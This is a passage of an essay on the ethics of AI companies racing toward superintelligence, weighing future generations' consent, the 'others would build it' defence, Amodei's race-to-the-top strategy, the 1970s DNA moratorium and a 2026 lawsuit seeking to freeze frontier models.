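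Future people can't consent. A sick man of 80 can accept a 20% risk of death for himself, but this doesn't give him the right to accept extinction for everyone who might live later. Young children can't consent to surgery either, so their parents decide for them and are supposed to consider only the children's interests. A guardian for later generations would see little benefit to them from an early launch and would probably accept a long wait, though not an endless one, since other dangers would threaten those generations too.

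On a strict person-affecting view, a guardian for future people would have nobody to represent. So appealing to consent only partly avoids the dispute about future people. People alive today are entitled to a say however much future people count, but whether anyone should speak for the unborn depends on whether the unborn count at all.

People who die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. This is a serious objection to a long government ban, which would stop willing people from developing or buying a technology that might save them. It is a weaker objection to a company that decides to wait, because the company exposes nobody to a new danger and leaves others free to act. Each developer is still deciding for everyone, although Amodei now says that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slowdown would give it time to deliberate.

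### Saving people alive today as a defence

Barnett defends developers by pointing to the people they might save. Many of his relatives could die if advanced AI arrives too late, and most other people have relatives in the same position. He thinks it reasonable to see Anthropic as a force for good if the chance of catastrophe is low or if delay would do little to reduce it. He also wants developers to balance speed against safety.

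One critic asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replied that he judges actions by their consequences and isn't convinced that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Another critic asked whether Barnett's dying relatives would agree to risk human extinction to save themselves, and suspected they would not. This question is harder for him because he is defending the risk partly for their sake. Some might agree, but others may care more about their grandchildren or humanity's survival than about living longer themselves.

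Barnett's two conditions are a fair test of whether speed helps people alive today, but a developer who agrees with Amodei can't easily meet either. A 10% to 25% chance of disaster is not low, and Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce it greatly. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, or who thinks that safety researchers would learn little by waiting, can use the defence more easily. Even then, the defence justifies developing AI quickly only if the company also does the safety work that takes little time.

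### The claim that someone else would build it

Amodei's January essay also gives the most common defence, that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If all companies in democratic countries stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue. The taxi driver's equivalent excuse would be that another driver will jump the bridge if he refuses. It has some force only if the same passengers would otherwise be in the other car and he is more likely than the other driver to get across. Even then, he should try to have the bridge closed.

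Whether the defence works therefore depends on what a company's presence changes. Suppose that without the company, the first superintelligence would arrive a year later and the risk would be 20%. If the company's safety work lowers the risk to 18%, its presence is good for both present and future people. If the race it joins raises the risk to 22%, its presence is bad however much future people count, because launching a year earlier justifies a risk increase of at most about 0.86 percentage points. If the risk rises by half a percentage point, the earlier launch is worth it if only present people count, but not quite worth it if future people count at a discount of 1.5%.

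In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by starting a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety methods, partly because they compete for employees who care about safety. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but as its CEO he is not a neutral judge. An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable made a similar case on LessWrong, and put the chance that his work was a horrible mistake at about 25%.

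The industry's history also gives reason for doubt. Häggström writes that distrust of DeepMind helped create OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Each new company could claim to be safer than earlier ones, but it also added to the competition. He accepts that rivalry explains why developers keep going but denies that it excuses them. He compares each developer to a player who always chooses private gain in a game where everyone would do better by cooperating.

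Cooperation has worked before in a smaller field. In 1974, a committee of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be deadly. Researchers kept to the moratorium despite disagreeing about the danger. A conference in 1975 let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which loosened as the experiments proved mostly safe. Paul Berg, who chaired the committee, later said that they had overestimated the risks but that caution had been sensible, given how little they knew. Cooperation is harder in AI because far more money and military power are at stake, but the example shows that researchers can keep to a pause and later lift it.

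Häggström thinks people too readily use China as a reason not to slow down, since Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. Amodei is more worried that authoritarian governments would break an agreement to slow down, because he sees no good way to enforce one. He proposes restricting their access to advanced chips to give democratic countries a few years' lead, which they can use to build AI more carefully. If they get that lead, a company that doesn't use the time to take more care will have a much weaker defence in pointing to its rivals.

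The defence is also hard to reconcile with opposing rules that would bind every company, because a developer who wants to slow down but fears competitors should welcome such rules if they are workable. Amodei's conduct is more consistent on this point than his January essay suggested. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

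Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers can lower the risk through their choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is right that the odds aren't fixed, but the more a developer can lower the risk, the harder it is to excuse launching before doing so.

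### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

In November 2026, four American nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In their complaint, the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

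The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, among other practices, are unlawful. When Bot Mutiny published its report the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

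The plaintiffs don't need to show that future people count, because the dangers they describe threaten people alive today. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the four groups, stresses biological weapons and cyberattacks. Concern for living people alone could justify a freeze until the companies fixed known faults, if the fixes lowered the risk enough. But a freeze lasting decades would be much harder to justify without giving weight to later generations. An order against these five defendants would also leave other developers free to continue, so its effect on the total risk would depend on how quickly they caught up and how careful they were.
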